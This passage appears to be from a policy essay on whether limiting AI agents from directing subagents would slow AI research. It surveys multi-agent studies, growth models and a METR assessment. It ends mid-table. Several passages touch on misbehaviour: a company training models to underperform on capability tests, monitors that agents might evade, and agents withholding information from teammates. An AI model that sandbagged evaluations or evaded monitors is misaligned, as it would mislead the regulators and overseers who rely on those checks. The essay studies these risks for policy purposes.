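In a second test, each of five agents saw only some of the clues, so they had information to exchange. Debate scored 18.2%, compared with 10.9% for voting without discussion. Both scores were below the 25% expected from random guessing, while one agent that saw all the clues scored 92.5% with only 777 tokens. The small model isn't the only cause of the groups' poor results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a study of 15 models by Li, Naito and Shirado in which groups with the information split among their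 members got 30.1% right and a single agent with all of it got 80.7%.

For a pacing rule, equal compute is the right comparison because a ban on delegation wouldn't stop a company from sampling many answers or letting one agent think for longer. But comparing tokens leaves out time. In the earlier example of the slow training program, five subagents finish their tests about four times as fast as a single agent. The team and the single agent do the same five runs, so a comparison of quality per token would show no difference. Repeated sampling wouldn't save that time, because five agents that each do the whole job take as long as one.

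### Jobs that split and jobs that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT, is the largest controlled comparison of agent teams. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. A centralized team has an orchestrator. In a decentralized team, agents debate as equals, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some contact between subagents. The first version, in December 2025, covered 180 configurations (combinations of model, team and benchmark) on four benchmarks. A later version covers 260 on six, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in July 2026 under a new title.

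The table gives the average scores of a single agent and of a team with an orchestrator.

| Job | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information across web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
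| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

(The first version gives the gain on financial analysis as 80.9%.) Teams of equals that debated did better than teams with an orchestrator on the web searches and the office tasks, gaining 9.2% and 5.6%. On the Minecraft jobs, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% for the hybrid and 70% for independent agents. Across all the results, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average.

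Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One subagent reads the news on a company, another reads its official filings, a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. Making a stone wall in Minecraft is harder to divide because an agent looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall, in that order. The orchestrator split this task among three subagents, but only the third did anything useful. The first was assigned to look up the recipe, which takes a single step, and the second to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

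Some of these losses may come from the small token budgets. Kim and colleagues held the average at 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took 7.2 turns, which left about 670 tokens per turn, while a team with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns, which left about 170. With so few tokens, messages between agents can easily leave too little room for reasoning, but they might matter far less for agents that work for hours. Delegation also adds overhead that grows with the job. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* points out that an orchestrator often has to repeat the same information in several context windows.

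The paper's best-known figures are that independent agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator contains this to 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not how many more mistakes a team makes. Going by the paper's overall success rates, a single agent failed 53% of tasks, a team with an orchestrator failed 54%, and independent agents failed 63%, about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. Error amplification by itself didn't predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measures.

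### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent can do about 45% of the tasks. If this held generally, it would matter a great deal for pacing, because a limit on delegation would remove less capability as models improved.

The threshold comes from a statistical model fitted to all 260 configurations. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

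0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. The 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the other number held fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

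The result is also weaker than Kim and colleagues make it sound. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark aren't independent. When they correct for this, the number that produces the threshold, −0.236, no longer counts as a confirmed effect. They say the correction still supports the threshold because a different effect is still confirmed, the link between performance and the single agent's score. But that link is positive, and it may show only that jobs that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

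There are also exceptions. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, already past the threshold, but 79% with an orchestrator. On the command-line jobs, single agents scored well below the threshold, yet an orchestrator made the results worse. The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases on the software bugs and command-line jobs, though each case rested on just 20 tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version, calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which seems about right.

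Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows why no single number should be expected. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability *a*, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability *b*. Discussion then lowers accuracy whenever the agents start above

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If agents correct 18% of wrong answers and abandon 22% of right ones, the threshold is 45%. If they correct 30% and abandon 10%, it's 75%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the ratio between the two rates to reproduce the 45% figure, and notes that it was not measured. A reliable outside check that rejects bad changes raises the threshold toward 100%.

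Many AI experiments have such a check. In the earlier example, the orchestrator could time each new version of the training program and see whether the test score had dropped. A single agent could use the same check, so the check alone doesn't favor teams. Companies also tend to give better models harder work. A model that scores above 45% on today's tasks may score well below that on the research its developer wants done next.

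All nine models in these tests, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were more than a year old by December 2026.

### Bigger and deeper teams

A cap on the number of agents matters only if a larger team would do better than one within the cap. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of every size from one to eight agents, using two families of open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first agent wrote the answer. With the larger models, performance typically rose and then fell as the team grew. With the smaller models, teams didn't reliably match a single agent.

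A longer conversation alone might confuse a model, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with neutral filler that kept the total length the same for every team. On abstract algebra, the larger Qwen model scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. Each team answered the 17 questions three times, so these scores are 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The drop from four agents to eight is only four answers, which is weak evidence for a general rule about team size. Llama's score on logical reasoning fell by 27 points between one agent and eight, which is harder to dismiss, especially since the eight agents used far more compute.

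These teams had no division of labor, though, and their agents never worked in parallel. Software projects are a closer match to what orchestrators do. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) takes its title from Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, in which he argued that adding people can make a project less productive. Wu, Liang and Hu had between one and 32 agents build eight web applications, using Kimi K2 Turbo, a 2025 model. For nearly all of the applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

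This doesn't make eight the best team size, because the measurement covers token use but not quality, and total token use kept rising as the team grew. Some of the early fall could be because a product manager and an architect use about the same number of tokens on every project, so adding programmers would lower the average even if no agent worked any better.

Wu and colleagues then built a more structured team, in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists and limits their contact with each other. On five applications, it completed 84% of the required functions, against 51% for MetaGPT, an earlier system of agents with fixed roles, but it used four times as many tokens. The comparison with Claude Code, used to represent ordinary coding agents, is fairer because the two used nearly the same number of tokens. The team completed 85.7% and Claude Code 82.0%, but the team took 34% longer.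 All these systems ran on moonshot-v1-8k, an older model, and five applications are too few for firm conclusions.

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) represent a job as a graph in which lines connect steps that depend on each other. A line is a bridge if removing it would split the graph in two. In the slow training program, the tests of faster data loading and of numbers with fewer digits are connected only when the orchestrator merges them, so a separate subagent can take each one. Repairing a single bug offers few places to divide the work, because every step depends on several others. Yuan and colleagues found that subagents tend to help when a few bridges connect the parts of a job, and that a single agent often does better on tightly connected work. Their system starts subagents only where it predicts a bridge.

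They also found that neither a larger pool of agents nor deeper delegation reliably helped. If that holds for AI research, a cap on delegation depth would be a small burden and would do little to slow it. But results on team size are mixed. ScaleMAS, the system in which equal agents share a common store of messages, was still improving at 128 agents on one of its four tests.

### When the work no longer fits in one context window

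Subagents also let a job use more text than one agent can hold at once. *OrchBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses a simulation to score plans for dividing up work, varied how much text each agent could hold. At 16,000 tokens, teams led single agents by 0.302 on its measure of quality, because a single agent had to keep compressing its notes and lost information each time. At 128,000 tokens, the lead shrank to 0.007, and teams did worse in 82% of the combinations of model and problem.

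The teams' remaining lead came from the largest problems, those with 100 subtasks. On these, a single agent had to compress its notes 240 times on average even with the larger window, and teams scored 0.362 higher. The single agent did better on problems with 10, 20 or 50 subtasks.

So larger context windows would make a ban on delegation less limiting for jobs of a given size, but the jobs are also growing. An AI company that wants agents to run a month of experiments could fill almost any window, and long projects like this are the ones a pacing rule would most need to affect.

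### Agents that withhold help

Some teams fail because the agents don't cooperate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together do worse than one alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) asked whether current training produces agents that can collaborate without a fixed protocol.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) made cooperation as easy as they could. Ten copies of a model had 20 rounds to complete tasks, each of which required several pieces of information that other agents held. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and the researchers instructed every agent to maximize the group's revenue. A simple program that always asked for information, shared it and submitted finished tasks completed 204 tasks.

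OpenAI's o3 managed 17% of that, the weaker o3-mini 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best, 79%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, the score was only 15%. The agents were holding information back although they gained nothing from doing so. Across eight models from 2025, general ability didn't predict cooperation.

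The failures were often easy to fix, so a developer who wanted better teams would probably fix them fairly soon. Explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble with the steps, and a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information. An orchestrator might avoid some of the problem because it can pass information along itself, so the results apply more to groups of equals than to an agent that directs others.

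### Teams that an agent puts together itself

People designed most of the teams in these experiments. Kim and colleagues chose each structure in advance, Li and colleagues set the order in which agents spoke, and Wu and colleagues set the roles. According to *MS-Eval*, the main agent in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor instead decides how to split a job while working on it, which is the activity a limit on delegation would restrict.

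An orchestrator that is free to choose can build the Minecraft wall itself and use subagents only for financial analysis. A limit can remove only the delegation that would otherwise happen, and a sensible company delegates where it helps. Kim and colleagues' average change of −0.3% includes many teams that nobody would have used, so it is a poor guide to what a limit would take away. The 81% gain on work that splits well is a better guide, at least for research that divides as neatly as financial analysis.

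This assumes that agents can tell when to delegate and can design a decent team. There is some evidence that agents using GPT-5, a 2025 model, couldn't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which software designed the teams automatically. On one set of 588 problems, those teams scored between 20.2% and 63.0% and cost between $427 and $9,239. A vote among five answers from a single agent scored 57.0%. A system that people built for the subject, with specialized tools, scored 96.5% and cost $555. The tools probably account for much of that score, and a single agent could use them too.

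*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) uses newer models, the three sizes of GPT-5.6, and gives more freedom to the orchestrator, which decides how many subagents to start and what to assign them. In one version, its instructions cover only how the delegation tools work and the need to avoid conflicting assignments. In each of the 200 tasks, the agents rebuild a complete program from its documentation and a working copy whose code they can't see. The programs range from small command-line utilities to the video software FFmpeg. These tasks resemble real projects much more than exam questions do, but the agents always have a working program to compare theirs with, and AI researchers usually don't.

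These tests include almost no AI research. The command-line tasks in Kim and colleagues' experiment include some training of machine learning models, along with system administration and security. Using an orchestrator lowered the score on these tasks by 19%, with each model tested on 20 short tasks.

Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models was real AI research on a much larger scale, and its parallel agents did far better than two human researchers. But the comparison doesn't show how well one agent would have done with the same $18,000 of compute. A single agent might have missed ideas that the parallel agents found, or it might have repeated less work. Even if it had matched their results, it would have needed 33 days of nonstop work to put in the same 800 hours, though people could have shortened that by starting more agents themselves.

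## Whether a limit would slow compounding AI labor

AI labor compounds when agents help to build a better model, which then does more research, or better research, on the next one. A limit on delegation would slow this feedback only if four things are true:

1. A shortage of research labor holds back AI progress.
2. AI labor grows largely because companies run more agents at once.
3. Companies can't run that many agents unless agents direct other agents.
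4. Developers can't get the same labor another way.

Researchers disagree about the first premise. The second and third apply more to a future with millions of agents than to the present, and the fourth is the weakest.

### A model of research that feeds on itself

Most mathematical work on this feedback starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives it in this form:

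*g* = *θ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, such as how much a company can get done with a fixed set of computers, and *g* is its growth rate. *L* is research labor and *θ* is a constant. The parallelization exponent, *λ*, measures how much adding workers in parallel speeds up research. If *λ* is 0.4, ten times as many workers make progress only 2.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the first problem "stepping-on-toes" and the second "fishing-out".

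Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many agents on the same computers, so labor grows in proportion to software:

*L* = *cA*

The constant *c* is the amount of labor the company gets from each unit of software. It is higher if the company has more computers or organizes its agents better. Putting this into the first equation gives

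*g* = *θ* · *c*^*λ* · *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Each improvement in software adds workers but also leaves fewer ideas to find. If *λ* is larger than *β*, the extra workers outweigh the loss of ideas and growth accelerates. If *λ* is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the work.

Nobody has good estimates of either exponent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages results for three fields of AI research and gets *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which would mean acceleration. But only one of the three 90% intervals for the ratio *λ*/*β* lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses *λ* = 0.4 and divides it by an estimated ratio of 1.25 to get *β* = 0.32. It measures research in dollars rather than workers, and another calculation in its documentation uses *λ* = 0.14. The Google DeepMind paper describes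 the evidence as inconclusive but recommends that developers prepare for acceleration anyway.

### What a limit does in the model

None of these sources applies the model to a limit on delegation, so the results below are an extension of it.

A ban on spawning or a cap on depth would mostly lower *c*, because the company would get less labor from the same software and computers. Cutting *c* tenfold divides the growth rate at any given level of software by 10^*λ*. This divisor is 2.5 at *λ* = 0.4 and 5 at *λ* = 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration. But *c* doesn't affect whether *λ* is larger than *β*, so growth that would have accelerated without the limit still accelerates with it, starting from a lower rate.

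A cap on the total number of agents a company runs would instead hold *L* fixed. Software would still improve, but the improvements would no longer add workers. Each doubling would take longer than the last because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

The table shows how long a 512-fold improvement in software (nine doublings) would take if AI did all the research. The starting rate is one doubling every 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency.

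| Exponents from | No limit | *c* cut tenfold | *L* fixed at its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* (*λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.32) | 2.7 years | 6.7 years | 11 years |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (*λ* = 1.40, *β* = 1.01) | 1.3 years | 32 years | 290 years |

The same limit therefore causes a delay of either four years or about thirty. The second row is hard to believe. With *λ* above 1, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ord's version of the model rules out. Computing power also grew quickly during the years those estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from computing power. Still, a pacing limit would cause a much longer delay if *λ* is high, and this is one of the numbers that AI companies could help to estimate more precisely by publishing data on their research.

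Fixing the number of agents fixes *L* only if the agents don't improve. Suppose each agent's output grows with software as *A*^*m*. Growth is then proportional to *A*^(*λm* − *β*) and accelerates when *m* exceeds *β*/*λ*, which is 0.80 for the exponents in the first row and 0.72 for those in the second. So if doubling software makes each agent at least about 75% more productive (*m* = 0.81), a cap on the number of agents wouldn't prevent acceleration under either set of exponents.

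Nobody knows what *m* is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* includes a case in which software progress makes agents more capable instead of more numerous. It assumes that labor rises in direct proportion (*m* = 1), but warns that this may be wrong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two kinds of progress separately. Efficiency gives a company more AI research from each unit of computing power, and capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A cap on the number of agents would restrain efficiency gains but not capability gains. Ord points out that a model that treats labor as just computing power times efficiency describes a "labour explosion", and that an intelligence explosion has yet to be modeled.

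### Whether labor or computing power is scarcer

Agents need computers to run experiments, so if computers are the scarcer input, removing some agents changes little. A company might have enough computers to run 1,000 experiments a week and enough agents to prepare 3,000. If a rule halved the number of agents, the company could still run 1,000, because the remaining agents could prepare 1,500. A tenfold cut would limit the company to 300 experiments a week.

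In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily labor can replace computing power in AI research. They used two models and got opposite answers. In the first, labor and computing power are strong substitutes, so a company with enough AI labor could keep accelerating its research without adding computers. The second accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and in it labor can hardly replace computing power. They had little data on research compute and wages, so neither answer is firm.

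The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers have to test ideas at nearly full scale. They can already sometimes use very small models to predict how a large one will behave. But small experiments may be much less informative about the largest models, and companies haven't published enough to settle the question.

If the second model is right, the case for a limit is much weaker, because adding agents wouldn't cause the runaway progress that a limit is meant to prevent. A limit also wouldn't slow progress much unless it made agents scarcer than computers.

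There is also a middle position. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With this formula, a tenfold cut in labor would make progress about 3.5 times slower if computing power stayed the same. A company could partly offset the slowdown by buying more computers, but it would need about 17 times as many to offset it fully.

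Measured software progress may also owe less to researchers' cleverness than the models assume. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it could come from better training data and from a few new methods that help mainly when a company trains with a lot of computing power. Gains from those methods depend on more computers, but better data comes partly from labor, since agents can write practice problems and check the answers. The finding therefore doesn't clearly count for or against the first premise.

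*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible bottlenecks. Research could run short of people for the tasks that agents can't do, or of computing power to run agents or train new models. A large training run can also take three months or more, and adding agents doesn't shorten the wait unless they find a more efficient way to train or a way to improve the existing model without starting again. Ord shows that the most extreme kind of growth, in which software rises toward infinity by a definite date, requires the time between rounds of improvement to shrink toward zero.

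The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge the reasons for this finding. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Agents can supply ideas, so even this researcher might be short of labor. On balance, the first premise looks partly true. Labor matters, but less than in the simple growth model, where research needs only labor.

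### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI development. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees to review Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and AI use, and to interview about 15 people at the company.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were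 too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The scores come from well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well they carry over to messier work.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But the public has to take the 80% largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

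Tadepalli thinks the 80% figure overstates AI's contribution. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR ruled out only training compute as the cause. If labor and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain under Greenblatt's formula. AI's share would then be 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%. The correction depends on how much computing power Anthropic moved into research, which isn't public.

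None of this evidence isolates the effect of orchestration. METR's published figures give AI's share as a whole, without a breakdown by stage of training. The 80% could include the effects of better models, longer runs, engineers who each keep several agents busy, and agents that direct other agents. To separate these effects, METR would have to compare teams using the same model and the same computing power, with delegation switched on for some and off for others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee agents and how companies divide their computing power. A figure for the share of agents that other agents started would be better evidence on the second and third premises than any of these.

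### More workers or faster ones

For overall progress to double, research labor has to much more than double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that because training compute accounts for some of the progress in AI and didn't speed up, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to grow by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to around ten times. (Cotra belongs to METR but had no part in the assessment.) Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. In July, METR had put the necessary increase lower, at around 3.5 times.

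Cotra says this is more like each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside than like having ten people in place of one, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration" and says even a fourfold gain was very unlikely at the time.

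This counts against the second premise, because workers get in one another's way more when there are ten times as many of them than when they are ten times as fast. In the growth model, matching a tenfold increase in speed with numbers alone would take 10^(1/*λ*) times as many workers, which is about 27 times as many at *λ* = 0.7 and 316 times as many at *λ* = 0.4. Better and faster models seem likelier to produce most of the gain, though agents are cheap enough that running hundreds per researcher isn't absurd.

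There is also some evidence for the premise that growth comes from parallel work. Barlark's summary quotes one Anthropic researcher who says people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work, and another who credits Claude with letting the company try many more experiments at once. But ten ideas don't necessarily need ten agents, since one agent can write the code for all of them.

### How many agents people could direct

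The third premise depends on scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how large an AI workforce a single company could run. OpenAI has enough inference compute to produce roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that agents reach the level of human experts without becoming more expensive to run, and that OpenAI uses all its inference compute for research.

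AI companies employ thousands of researchers at most. If 2,000 people shared 20 million agents, each would be responsible for 10,000. On the earlier assumptions about review, a person who reads one summary for every 50 tasks can keep up with about 167 agents, so 2,000 people could cover 334,000, less than 2% of the total. Something other than a person would have to divide up nearly all of the work.

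Present research is much further from that point. Engineers at Anthropic each merge about eight times as much code per quarter as engineers there did between 2021 and 2025, and the company describes them as "directing and reviewing, rather than typing it themselves". Anthropic adds that the increase in useful work is almost certainly smaller. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although some researchers saw signs that this could change soon. Many of the agents that engineers direct probably start subagents, but people could have produced a good part of the speedup by starting and checking agents themselves.

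A limit on delegation would therefore reduce AI labor less now than in a few years. This is mostly an advantage for pacing, because companies would lose little at first and the limit would begin to constrain them as the number of agents outgrew the number of people. But a trial of the limit today would be a poor test of its later effect.

### What developers would do instead

A company that couldn't let agents direct other agents would look for other ways to use inference compute for research, starting with longer runs by single agents. The length of tasks that models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, by the middle of 2028 agents will be able to do research projects that take a person several months. Working alone also slows an agent less than it might seem, because one agent can run several experiments at once. In the example of the slow training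 program, the single agent's timed runs took about four times as long as the subagents' only because it ran one version at a time. With five computers, it could close that gap by timing all five versions together, though it would still have to write and repair them one after another.

Running one agent for longer is a poor replacement for running many agents when the thinking splits into many separate parts. One agent takes a thousand times as long to fix a thousand unrelated bugs as to fix one. Running the agent faster would help, but hardware limits its speed.

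A company could also take more samples, giving many copies of an agent the same problem and keeping the best result, without any agent directing another. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts succeed at least once 99.4% of the time. In the experiments on teams, voting among separate answers often beat discussion that used the same compute. But sampling requires a reliable way to recognize the good result. Most of the attempts also repeat one another, so *λ* in the growth model would probably be lower for samples than for a team that divides up its work.

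Better models are the most important substitute for more agents. In its account of its training-code test, Anthropic doesn't attribute the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup to larger teams. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises the possibility that even a huge number of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius. If so, a company might prefer a few excellent agents even without a limit.

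A cap on the number of agents would strengthen that preference. If the company couldn't run more agents, it could use the leftover inference compute to run larger models or let each agent think longer. Developers would then have an extra reason to make individual agents as capable as possible, which is the kind of progress that is most important for a pacing rule to slow. This side effect is speculative, since companies already want more capable models for other reasons, but it is a good argument for limiting total tokens instead of the number of agents.

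Finally, people could write the orchestrator as an ordinary program. An engineer might spend an afternoon writing a script that reads a list of 1,000 research questions, starts an agent on each, runs a standard test on the results and keeps whatever passes. A ban on agents directing agents wouldn't cover this script or the nightly program described earlier. Because the company can run the script as often as it likes and other teams can copy it for free, one afternoon of human work could start a very large amount of AI labor.

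Such a script can't change its plan as it runs. If the first 50 results show that the other 950 questions are pointless, an orchestrating agent could drop them, while the script would carry on until a person noticed. The engineer could fix this by having the script prompt a model for a new list of questions after each batch, but then the model would be deciding what the agents work on, and a regulator could reasonably call it an orchestrator. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of scripts and orchestrating agents on AI research, so it's hard to say how much a company would lose by sticking to fixed scripts. ScaleMAS, which has no orchestrator, did better than a system that had one, but on tasks other than AI research.

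### What is left of the argument

Suppose that a ban on agents starting other agents at first removes 90% of a company's AI labor, and that substitutes then bring it back to half its old level. Both figures are invented. Research would then take 1.3 times as long as without the ban at *λ* = 0.4, and 1.6 times as long at *λ* = 0.7, so a year's progress would take between 16 and 20 months. Without the substitutes, research would take 2.5 times as long at *λ* = 0.4 and 5 times as long at *λ* = 0.7. Safety researchers could use the four to eight extra months, but growth would still accelerate if it was going to accelerate without the ban.

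The argument is stronger for a rule that limits AI labor regardless of who or what directs it. A token budget for all of a company's research agents would cover long runs, repeated samples and scripts. It would also keep more efficient software from adding workers, because a company with a more efficient model still couldn't run more agents than the budget allowed. Such a rule has little to do with delegation and is close to a limit on computing power.

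The budget would also have to shrink as models improved. If the research a company gets from each token doubled every year, a regulator who wanted to hold total AI labor constant would have to halve the budget every year, and would need a way to measure research per token to know that halving was enough.

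## What a limit would cost and how it compares with other ways to slow AI research

In the invented case at the end of the growth argument, a ban on agents starting other agents stretched a year of AI research to 16 to 20 months. A ban that covered everyone would also slow other work, including medical research and computer security. Other rules might delay AI research as much with less harm to other work.

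### Slower software, science and security work

A limit would mainly slow work that can be divided into many parts. Suppose a medical research group wants to check 2,000 published drug trials for errors, at 15 minutes each. A single agent would need three weeks, while an orchestrator with 20 subagents would need about a day. Delays in medicine can lead to deaths. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

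The research group could recover most of the time with a script, since it knows in advance which trials to check. Security work is harder to script because one weakness often suggests where to look for the next. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems while it delayed training its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's models did much of the finding, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Those models may or may not have used subagents, but if each issue took an agent an hour, one agent would need about two years for all of them and 20 would need just over five weeks.

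Attackers wouldn't follow a general ban, but defenders would have to respond with agents that work alone or that people start themselves. Amodei warned in a September essay that in six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

A rule that covered only AI research would avoid most of this cost, if a regulator could tell AI research from ordinary programming. A rule that covered only AI companies' internal use of agents would spare their customers. But the regulator would have to decide what counts as internal use, because an AI company could pay an outside firm to produce training data with the firm's own agents, or could train on records of its customers' sessions.

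*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that companies use at least, say, 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. To close the same loophole, companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data. An internal rule on delegation would probably need both promises too.

### Monitors and testers that other agents run

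AI companies use agents to check other agents, and some of these checkers start agents of their own. Anthropic gives the example of a code reviewer that starts a separate agent to verify each fault. Under a ban, the reviewer would have to verify its own findings. A ban would also rule out a tester that starts subagents to investigate each suspicious result, but it would still allow a monitor that ordinary software attaches to every agent, because no agent starts the monitor.

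Losing such testers could undermine pacing. A company might train its models to do badly on tests of research ability so that regulators underestimate the models. AI Futures Project suggests having automated auditors review all of a company's AI research for signs of this. People can shut AI auditors down and wipe their memories afterward, which helps protect the company's secrets.

Exempting safety research from the limit may be hard because most research probably mixes safety with capabilities (whatever makes AI more capable). AI Futures Project expects regulators to find the two very hard to separate, partly because companies know much more about their own work than regulators do. For example, Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models was safety research, but a better way to train a strong model with weak supervision could also improve a commercial product.

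AI Futures Project would rather require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capabilities work as safety work would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. A similar rule for delegation would let agents direct other agents on any work the company published.

That could suit experiments, but it's a poor fit for monitors, because publishing how a monitor works could help models or attackers evade it. It might be better to exempt monitors based on their permissions. An agent that can read logs and raise an alarm, but can't change code or start a training run, isn't much use for building the next model.

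### Competitors that don't comply

A national law could bind every AI company in the United States, but not those in China. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would still need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models. The hypothetical ban delayed a year's research by four to eight months, so it could eliminate the whole lead, though China's progress would probably slow as well.

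Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. In Parrack's view, the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which becomes more valuable as companies learn to turn it into AI researchers and workers. But a limit on orchestration would interfere with that conversion. Nine times as many chips can run nine times as many agents, but someone or something has to direct them. A ban would therefore hurt the country with more chips most, unless both countries adopted it.

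The table shows how far each narrower rule would avoid the three costs.

| Narrower rule | Slower outside work | Lost monitors and testers | Help for competitors | Line it must draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
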